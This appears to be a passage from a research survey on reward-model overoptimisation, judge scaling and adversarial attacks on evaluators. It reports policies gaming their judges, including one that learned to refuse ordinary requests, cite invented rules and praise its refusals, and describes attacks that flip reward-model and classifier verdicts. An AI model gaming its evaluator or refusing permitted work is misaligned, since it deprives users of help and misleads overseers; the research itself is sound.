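The evaluator's size does not appear in this formula either. But the proof assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset. A pretrained reward model can generalise from one response to another, and a larger one may do so better, so the theory leaves out one of the main reasons to expect size to help.

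Their experiment used a 70B gold model and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each used to select from up to 8,192 responses. At every size, the peak gold score grew with the number of comparisons almost exactly as the formula predicts. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. Because the team fitted each size separately, the fits don't show whether the larger reward models reached higher peaks.

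### Stronger policies

A larger evaluator usually has to judge a larger policy, which might find errors faster. Gao and colleagues optimised 1.2B and 6B policies against the same 12M reward model, then against a 3B one. The 6B policy started at higher quality and gained less. Contrary to what they expected, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance as the 1.2B policy's, and the gap between its reward model score and its gold score was also about the same.

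One suggested explanation is that this kind of training works like Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior. A larger policy would then start from a better point but have no extra power to exploit the evaluator. Two policy sizes, only five times apart, are too few to establish a trend.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, also found that larger policies gained less. With a 32B reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B policy. They suspect that inaccurate reward models are part of the reason.

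Results from Raychev and colleagues in 2026 suggest that larger policies may sometimes exploit an evaluator sooner. With a 4B reasoning judge, an 8B policy's gold rating peaked at about training step 130 and a 4B policy's at about step 320. Policies of 0.6B and 1.7B were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. With a judge that gave only a verdict, without reasoning, larger policies reached higher ratings throughout the range tested.

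The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps and Gao and colleagues measured KL distance. A policy that moves further in each step can peak after fewer steps without being better at finding errors. In Gao and colleagues' runs, however, the 6B policy moved less per step than the 1.2B policy.

### Retraining the evaluator

Developers can also limit overoptimisation by collecting new comparisons from the current policy and training a new evaluator on them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total over k rounds is

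R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would raise the gain from about 1.4 to about 3.2. The benefit is proportional to β, so retraining helps a fragile evaluator more than a robust one. Retraining does not reduce the regressional errors that α reflects.

The formula also implies that k rounds multiply both the height of the peak and its distance by k. This cannot continue indefinitely, because each round covers a shorter distance as k grows, and the underlying formula fails at short distances. Gao and colleagues expected a limit but did not know where it was.

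Bai and colleagues had already tried retraining with human raters. They added comparisons of answers from their best policies to the existing data and trained new reward models. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, people preferred a policy trained this way to one trained on the original comparisons alone.

The evaluator's task also became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model's error rate, measured by disagreement with people, was 26% on the original comparisons, 30% on those from best-of-n sampling and 33% on those from the later policies, even though its training data included all three kinds.

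*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of retraining. The experiments used a 7B gold model, a 410M policy and reward models of 70M and 160M, with new labels for 1,000 instructions in each round. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and keeping all the earlier comparisons worked much better than using only the latest. For most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after four.

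This is less than the k-fold improvement in the formula, but the result is not a clean test of the formula. When the team kept earlier comparisons, the training data grew with each round. In some versions the policy also returned to its starting point each round, so the distances did not accumulate.

### Other tests of evaluator size

Some months before Gao and colleagues, Bai and colleagues used a different method and also concluded that larger reward models are more robust. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained reward models on each half, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They then trained policies against models from the first half and scored those policies with models from the second. The two sets of scores agreed early in training, but later the second set fell below the first, as would happen if the policies had begun to exploit the models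 they were trained against.

Bai and colleagues' main evidence about size is that larger checking models separated strong policies from weak ones more sharply. This shows that larger models discriminate better, but is only weak evidence about how much optimisation they can withstand. A more direct comparison held the policy's size fixed and varied the size of the reward model it trained against. Policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52B reward model. However, that model may share errors with the 52B model used to train the better policies. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for a similar reason: the training and checking models, each trained on one half of the data, may fail in the same ways.

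Even the 52B model made some errors that a policy could exploit. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it was right 86% of the time. In its three most confident mistakes, it preferred a fluent but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the fluent answer gave the total number of US presidential electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538.

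*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. These methods have no separate reward model, so the policy's own probabilities act as an implicit evaluator. The researchers trained models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Quality rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

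The 1B model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none under one of the three training methods. Smaller models also relied more on length. But because the same model served as both policy and evaluator, the experiment cannot show which role benefited from the larger size.

Their results also suggest that evaluators with equal loss can differ in robustness. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit evaluator was clearly related to the quality of the policy's summaries.

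Hou and colleagues measured quality with benchmarks that mostly have checkable answers, so they didn't need a gold model. Their 9B policy initially averaged 50.7 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training against a 9B reward model raised the average to 52.3, and training against a 32B one raised it to 53.5. When the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt during training instead of 4, the larger reward model's advantage shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6.

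On AlignBench, a test of general chat, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted to noise in the human preferences. If so, a larger reward model helps most where the labels are reliable.

Raychev and colleagues tested larger judges in creative writing, with one training run per setting. A 4B policy trained on verdicts alone reached a peak gold rating of 1488 with a 4B judge, 1549 with an 8B judge and 1719 with a 14B judge. These are Elo ratings, and the gap between 1488 and 1719 corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. All three policies peaked near the end of training, so the runs mostly show that larger judges helped policies improve. They provide less evidence about how much further optimisation each judge could have withstood. In a similar comparison in 2026, Liu and colleagues found that larger judges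 without written reasoning delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

### A gold standard that is also a model

Most of these curves show quality as scored by another model, which has errors of its own. In the riddle example, the 12M reward model, choosing from 30,000 drafts, eventually picked an answer about a pothole. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, a higher score than it gave the sponge answer. On that question the optimisation looks successful only because the gold model was wrong too.

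Raychev and colleagues found a similar problem across a set of outputs. In one setting, the gold model rated a policy highly even though 94% of its stories began with the same line. A person reading several of the stories would notice this immediately, but the gold model compared only stories written for the same prompt, so it could not detect repetition across prompts.

Human comparisons suggest that the gap between scores and quality is real, though its size is harder to measure. When Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare successive versions of a policy, they found less improvement than the reward model's scores had predicted. Much of the difference arose because the crowdworkers' conversations were unlike the training prompts, so the policy's exploitation of the evaluator explains only part of it.

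The formulas also depend on how policies find the evaluator's errors. In these experiments, policies found them by sampling answers or by gradual training, not by deliberate manipulation, which is known as adversarial Goodhart. KL distance would be a poor guide to safety if a policy could manipulate the evaluator, because a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter the policy's behaviour while barely increasing that distance.

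## Testing evaluators that reason before they score

A developer can have an evaluator think more instead of making it larger, and this works well on fixed tests. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta et al., 2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 as judges on RewardBench, with thinking on and off. The table shows each judge's accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's four categories.

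| Judge | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| 1.7B | 67.6% | 77.9% |
| 4B | 79.1% | 89.7% |

Thinking added about 10 points at every size, nearly as much as moving from 1.7B to 4B. At 4B, it required about 1.8 times as much computation. It also made the 4B judge less sensitive to padding. When the team lengthened the worse answers, the judge's consistency was 83% with thinking and 74% without.

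The gains were uneven. On safety comparisons, thinking barely helped the two smaller judges, and a written list of criteria helped the 1.7B and 4B judges more than thinking did. The 0.6B judge stayed below 50% on safety and on difficult chat questions even with thinking, so very small models may lack the ability that thinking is supposed to draw on.

### Training policies against both kinds of judge

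Liu and colleagues tested whether this advantage holds when a policy trains against the judge. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, set to its highest reasoning effort. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 models as judges.

The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion and learned in two stages. They first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its score, a method called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for accuracy. For a predicted score ŝ and a gold score s, the reward was

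1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

so an error of 3 points earned 0.89 and an error of 9 points earned nothing. The second stage mainly fixed formatting faults, such as endless repetition.

The team then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. A full run took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, and hosting a reasoning judge required another 32 GPUs.

Every judge that scored without reasoning failed, whatever its size. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally led to a higher peak. With the 14B judge, the team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none prevented reward hacking.

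Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of size using school maths problems, where the gold standard is the correct answer. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts without reasoning, and the policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang measured how much of a judge's initial ability to reject wrong answers was lost during training. A judge that accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later has lost (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16) ≈ 37% of that ability.

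Against the 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 98%, 82% and 37%. Larger judges also lost less within the Llama and OLMo families. But judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the three families lost from 37% to 85%, so family also mattered a great deal. Averaged over repeated runs, no policy improved by more than 4 percentage points on new problems.

### Errors that the gold standard missed

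The 4B and 8B reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem. Policies trained against them kept improving by the gold standard, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge reached a higher peak than those trained against the 1.7B judge without reasoning, but their gold scores later fell.

Liu and colleagues then read the policies' outputs. The Llama policy trained with the 4B judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and add text praising its own refusal, and it did so consistently across the 100 outputs they inspected. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to mark down answers designed to win a high score. The team rewrote the prompt to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

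The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which another model, GPT-4.1, compared each answer with one from a baseline system. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A Llama policy trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers learned a similar strategy. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, though its training took about six times as long.

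Whether these errors are subtle depends on who is reviewing them. Two strong judge models missed them, but a person who asked for an essay and received a refusal would notice immediately. If the online shop's assistant refused every return by citing a rule that did not exist, the first few complaints would reveal the error, but a shop that relied on a second model to check the judge might never find out.

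The reasoning judges left the developer worse off in one respect. A falling gold score showed when to stop training with the other judges, but with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the developer couldn't tell from the gold score that the policy's answers had become useless.

### Agreement does not explain the difference

Higher agreement on fixed answers does not explain the reasoning judges' success by the gold standard. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The table compares these figures with what happened to the policies' gold scores.

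| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.88 | More severe reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | Better, but below high effort |
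| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | Kept rising |

The rubrics were lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each instruction. They raised the 14B judge's agreement above that of every reasoning judge, but ordinary reward hacking still followed. So the gold standard's criteria were not enough to reproduce the effect of its reasoning.

Ordinary reward hacking also returned without distillation. An 8B judge that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone agreed with the gold standard as often as the distilled 4B judge did, but the gold scores of policies trained with it fell. A developer comparing the two judges by agreement would have had no reason to expect this difference.

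The amount of reasoning also mattered. The team distilled gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at low, medium and high effort into separate 8B judges, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, respectively, before their verdicts. Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high scores from it sooner and had lower gold scores. On average, only policies trained with the high-effort judge matched the gold scores of those in the main experiment.

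### Did the small judges inherit a flaw?

The simplest explanation is that reasoning helped the small judges recognise quality. They may instead have copied gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning. A policy that exploited a shared blind spot would score higher with both the small judge and the gold standard, even if its answers were no better.

The ablations fit the second explanation well. Judges that reasoned without having learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did not produce the effect, even when their agreement was nearly equal. Policies trained with the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge also improved only slightly when measured by the gold standard. However, distillation could also have taught a better way to judge, and these comparisons cannot distinguish that from teaching bad habits. The outputs are stronger evidence, because a judge that recognised quality would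 not reward refusals of harmless requests.

Inheritance cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was fooled even though it played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, so they may share weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) offers better evidence that such weaknesses extend across model families. Zhou trained a 4B Qwen3 policy on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems, in a format that discouraged reasoning and kept accuracy low. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

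Zhou then showed the policy's wrong answers to judges that had not been used to train it. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of them before the policy's training and 57% after. The rate rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for a 14B Qwen3 judge. The 14B judge still accepted fewer wrong answers than the 4B judge, which accepted 91%, but the policy's training made both less reliable.

In the study by Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, the gold standard gave verdicts without reasoning. Reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs, but policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and the difference averaged 126 Elo points across all eight. In both studies, then, the most successful judges worked the same way as the gold standard.

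Raychev and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage may come from preferences the gold standard shares with judges of its own kind. To check this, they had a different judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, compare the best outputs from both kinds of training. It chose the outputs from training with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. Their result therefore does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies.

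The training methods also help reconcile the two studies. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, much as Liu and colleagues trained the judges that failed in their experiment without distillation. Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't ensure that the reasoning behind them will remain reliable on unfamiliar answers. In one test, a 4B reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

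The small judges probably inherited weaknesses from gpt-oss-120b, and these weaknesses probably steered the policies towards a strategy that fooled gpt-oss-120b. Some of them seem common among language models, which would explain why the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1. A firmer test would have people, or judges from several model families, score the same policies throughout training.

### Reasoning judges and checkable answers

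Tasks with known answers avoid the problem of a flawed gold model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was given the policy's solution but not the correct answer. Each reward was the average of eight separate verdicts.

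The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. A policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. When the team weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought and shortening its reply, the policy exploited it sooner. In this experiment, reasoning delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, much as extra parameters did for judges without reasoning.

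How a judge reasons may matter more than how much it reasons. Zhou compared two instructions for judging wrong answers that a policy had learned to make convincing. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the solution and compare, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. Simply adding reasoning is less dependable, and step-by-step prompting has raised false positives in some judges.

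The reason is straightforward. Suppose a judge solves the problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems.

In Zhou's test, this limit was about 7%. The recomputing judge accepted ten times as many wrong answers, so the policy's answer must have influenced the solution that the judge was supposed to work out independently. When Zhou used the independent check as the training reward, the false positive rate stayed at zero.

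This safeguard requires a correct answer to compare the assistant's reply against. A judge can calculate for itself whether a customer is within the shop's 30-day limit, but there is no single correct apology. Most of Liu and colleagues' instructions, like a request for an apology, had no single correct response.

### Thinking time under deliberate attack

More thinking can also help a model resist attempts to mislead it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at different levels of thinking. In one set of tests, the models had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text that an attacker controlled. A judge faces a similar task when a policy's answer contains text meant to sway it, although these models were solving problems rather than scoring answers.

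For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models did more thinking. The models had no special training against the attacks. Zaremba and colleagues contrast this with larger pretraining runs, which had brought limited gains in robustness.

They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how much thinking the model was using. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of thinking and 22.6 at the highest. The average was about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the improvement was not steady. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

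Thinking helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker could often rephrase a harmful request so that answering it no longer clearly broke a rule, and extra thinking then made little difference. Scoring the overall quality of an answer is similarly open to interpretation, which may be one reason gpt-oss-120b accepted invented rules even at its highest reasoning effort.

Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less and so become easier to mislead, although a developer could monitor for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most thinking than in typical cases, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

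Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One test hid an unrelated instruction in the text a model had to process. QwQ-32B ignored the instruction about 35% of the time with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens, and about 75% with a budget of 16,000. More reasoning made almost no difference when the model had to refuse plainly harmful requests.

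The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues counted harmful content in the reasoning as a failure. One 14B model's success rate against hidden instructions fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to fail. If each token independently had a 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, 1,000 tokens would reveal it about 10% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80%. A developer who publishes a judge's reasoning, or lets it trigger other software, therefore takes on a risk that grows with the length of the reasoning.

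*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra thinking helps most in models that are already robust, and helps more when attacked inputs resemble the training data. This could explain why reasoning protected Liu and colleagues' 1.7B judge less than the larger ones. If the proposal is right, extra thinking should also help less as optimisation moves a policy's answers away from those the judge learned from, while the policy gets better at exploiting the judge.

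## Attacking text evaluators of different sizes with equal effort

A policy in training comes across an evaluator's errors gradually, but an attacker searches for them directly. Researchers can therefore attack evaluators of every size with the same effort and count how many correct verdicts change. The result depends on which verdicts they attack and how they measure effort.

### Making the comparison fair

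Accuracy after an attack is a misleading measure of robustness when evaluators start at different accuracies. Suppose the same attack lowers a small spam filter's accuracy from 60% to 50% and a larger one's from 95% to 60%. The larger filter is still more accurate, but the attack overturned more than a third of its correct verdicts and at least a sixth of the smaller filter's. This is why the attack success rate that Howe and colleagues use leaves out verdicts that were already wrong.

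*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models as moderators of hateful posts, using rebuttals written in the style of a human annotator to try to change their verdicts. On one dataset, accuracy before any attack rose with size, from 65% at 2B to 79% at 9B. One attack cut it to 43% for the 2B model and 20% for the 9B model. The attack therefore overturned at least about a third of the 2B model's correct verdicts and three quarters of the 9B model's.

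Even so, the small model was not really robust. Under attack it labeled almost every post hateful, so it was right on 80% of the hateful posts and 5% of the harmless ones. An evaluator that always gives the same verdict can't be swayed, but it is useless, so a fair comparison needs separate accuracy figures for each label.

Attacking only correct verdicts can still put the larger evaluator at a disadvantage, because it gets more of the hard cases right and those verdicts are probably the easiest to overturn. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoided this problem by attacking only cases that every model in the comparison had judged correctly, but their test therefore leaves out the hard cases that only the better models get right.

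Researchers measure an attacker's effort in several ways. The simplest is to count iterations, or rounds of search. Another is to count FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation). Howe and colleagues also divide the attack's FLOPs by the FLOPs used to pretrain the model.

These measures can give different answers because each iteration runs the evaluator, and a larger evaluator takes more compute to run. The largest model in Howe and colleagues' study has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the compute needed for 1,500 iterations against the smallest model would allow only about one against the largest. The larger models always took more FLOPs to attack.

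Pretraining takes roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens FLOPs. Pythia, one of the two model families in the study, was trained on the same 300 billion tokens at every size, so its pretraining compute, like the compute per attack iteration, is proportional to the number of parameters. The same number of iterations therefore uses the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size. For the other family, Qwen2.5, the researchers had to estimate the number of training tokens.

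The right measure of effort depends on the attacker. If the online shop lets each customer send 20 messages, the number of attempts matters most. An outsider with a fixed amount of hardware is limited by FLOPs. Attack compute as a share of pretraining compute suits longer-term questions, where attackers' resources grow along with developers'. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly distinguishes between size making a model more robust and size only making attacks take more effort. Its results agree with earlier findings that size alone does not consistently improve robustness.

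An attack budget can also be too small to reveal a weakness. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever, a model that scores how well passages match a search query, before and after training it to resist simple edits. With a smaller search, the training appeared to cut attack success from 72% to 9%, but when the search could try 16 times as many edited texts, success fell only from almost 100% to 78%.

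The robustness of a prompted judge can also depend on its prompt. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 kinds of attack on judges with different prompts and underlying models. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the 2025 paper found that changing the prompt template alone could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A comparison that uses only one template may therefore measure how well that template suits each model.

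### Classifiers without special training

Howe and colleagues tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned each model into a classifier and trained it on 20,000 examples of a task. The two standard tasks were detecting spam and deciding whether an IMDB film review was positive. The two artificial tasks were checking whether two passwords matched (PasswordMatch) and deciding which of two words was longer (WordLength). In the last two, Helpful and Harmless, the model chose the better of two conversations from Anthropic's preference data, so these tasks are the closest to what a reward model does.

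Every attack added a short string to the end of the text. One guessed strings at random, one used the classifier's gradients to guide its search, and one searched without gradients. The gradient-guided attack searched for a separate string for each text, which makes it much stronger than an attack that has to find one string that works on every text.

Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack's median success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, the rate was higher against the 6.7B model than against the 124M model. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference.

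With Qwen2.5, greater size seemed to help on film reviews and Harmless but not on spam, and it had no clear benefit on Helpful. Differences between sizes were generally smaller than with Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models span a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues also suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, reduced the differences.

Accuracy without an attack did not predict these results. In spam detection, the smallest and largest Pythia models were both at least 98% accurate before the attack, so a developer comparing them on a fixed test would have seen almost no difference.

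Some of the variation between sizes is chance. In their first report on the project, in 2024, Howe and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and from slightly different points near the end of pretraining. These changes could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The researchers suggest that training can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary text, only some of which hold up under attack. Comparing one 4B evaluator with one 8B evaluator therefore reveals little about the effect of size.

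The effect of the attacker's effort was much more regular. If p is the attack success rate and C is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

p / (1 − p) = k · C^a,

where k and a are constants for a given model, task and attack. The left side is the odds of success. If a = 0.5, the attacker must spend four times as much to double the odds. When success is rare, p itself grows as C^a, so a developer can use cheap attacks to estimate how often expensive ones would succeed.

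For larger models, a was often lower, so extra effort gained the attacker less. But on WordLength, a tended to rise with the size of the Pythia models when the attack guessed strings at random. On spam, it rose with size in both families when the attack searched without gradients.

### Adversarial training

Developers usually train a security classifier to resist attacks before deploying it. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added the attacked versions to a pool with their correct labels, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for every model size, and accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

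Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more compute, and so did the whole process. A larger evaluator therefore makes better use of each attack, which matters when people write them by hand. If software can generate attacks with little effort, a smaller evaluator reaches the same robustness with less compute.

Larger models that started out more robust stayed ahead during adversarial training, but their lead did not grow. The benefit of size was clearer when the attack changed. Howe and colleagues trained models against attack strings at the end of the text, then tested them on strings inserted nine tenths of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model, regardless of size, reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning,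 although the team could do only one run per model for this test.

The pattern was different when the search method changed. Models of every size trained on the gradient-guided attack also resisted the weaker, gradient-free attack, roughly in proportion to their robustness against the original. Training on random strings instead helped small models more than large ones against the gradient-guided attack, whose success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%.

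In 2024, the same team had found that only the larger models benefited from training on random strings. The 2024 test used 10 iterations of the gradient-guided attack, while the later evaluations used up to 128, which may explain the disagreement. A large model might learn enough from random strings to resist a short search but not a long one.

### The balance between attack and defence

Both sides can spend more, so the long-run question is whose spending goes further. For each model size, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted the attacker's cost A against the defender's cost D, both on logarithmic scales. A line with slope s on such a plot means

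A ∝ D^s.

The slope was below 1 at every size. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the defender's effort raises the effort the attacker needs by only about 41%, so the attacker gains an advantage if both sides double their effort. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The defender's effort and the attacker's are not directly comparable, however, because the defender trains the evaluator once, while the attacker must work on every input. At a 2% success rate, the attacker needs an average of about 50 inputs for one success.

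The whole line also shifts with model size, so a slope below 1 at every size does not settle whether the attacker or the defender gains the advantage as models grow. Suppose the attacker's effort follows A = k · N^u · D^0.5, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of adversarial training. Increasing both N and D tenfold multiplies the attacker's effort by 10^(u + 0.5). If u is greater than 0.5, that effort rises more than tenfold, so the defender gains even though the slope at each size is only 0.5. Howe and colleagues saw the lines move in the defender's favour and suggest that, if this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more effort than defending it.

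*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses the same team's data to estimate how fast the compute a defender needs grows. Canale registered his analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. The main analysis covered eight Pythia models of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to detect spam. He measured the compute needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-iteration attack to 10%.

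The compute needed to defend a model grew with its size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, so the larger model needed about 38% as many. As a share of pretraining compute, the compute for defense fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

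This supports the idea that size shifts the balance towards the defender. The attack ran for the same number of iterations at every size, so its compute grew in proportion to model size, N. A tenfold increase in model size multiplied the attacker's compute by ten and the defender's by four. The attacker's compute therefore grew roughly as D^1.7, where D is the defender's compute, a slope well above 1.

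But the exponent may be too low. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, and the largest for only 5 rounds against attacks that strengthened quickly. Canale notes that this probably increased the effort needed to attack small models and made the growth with size look slower than it was. The four smallest models shared a training schedule, but their exponent of 0.25 is too uncertain to help, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The effort needed may also grow faster at larger sizes, but the evidence for this was not statistically significant.

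The exponents for the other tasks were lower, at 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for PasswordMatch and 0.49 for WordLength, although the last was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. All of these figures come from models trained on the same kind of attack used in the test. When models were trained only on random strings, none of any size reached the 10% target against the gradient-guided attack. An efficient defence against a known attack may therefore offer little protection against a new one, whatever the model's size.

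### Attacks on reward models

An attacker can change a classifier's decision by pushing its score across a threshold, but with a reward model that compares two answers, the attacker usually has to raise the worse answer's score above the better one's. Tamber and colleagues tested this on three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers trained them on 26 million preference pairs. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, none had adversarial training.

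They edited the worse answers in up to 512 steps, keeping the edits that raised the score most. Some attacks made simple changes to characters and words, some used gradients to choose replacements, and some chose words that were plausible in context according to a language model. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the better answer and counted a success if the answer's score rose at all. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting failed attacks as 512 steps.

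| Attack | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Gradient-guided replacements | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Plausible replacements | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3B model resisted edits best, and the 8B model did about as badly as the 1B model. The 8B model also rewarded unrelated sentences about four times as often as the 1B model, though still rarely.

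If the 8B model takes eight times as much compute to run as the 1B model, the average editing attack on it took about six to nine times as much compute as one on the smaller model. An attacker paying for hardware would therefore find the 8B model harder to beat, but one limited by the number of steps would not.

The comparison includes only one model of each size, so the 3B model's lead may be partly luck. The models also started from different releases, Llama 3.2 for the two smaller ones and Llama 3.1 for the largest. The results still count against the idea that a larger, more accurate reward model will automatically be more robust.

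An attacker doesn't need access to a reward model's internals. Plausible replacements rely only on the model's scores, yet they succeeded more often than gradient-guided replacements at every size, and in fewer steps. They also produce much more readable text than the other edits, so a gibberish filter would probably miss more of them. Some attackers may not need to search at all, since even large judges accept certain trivial inputs.

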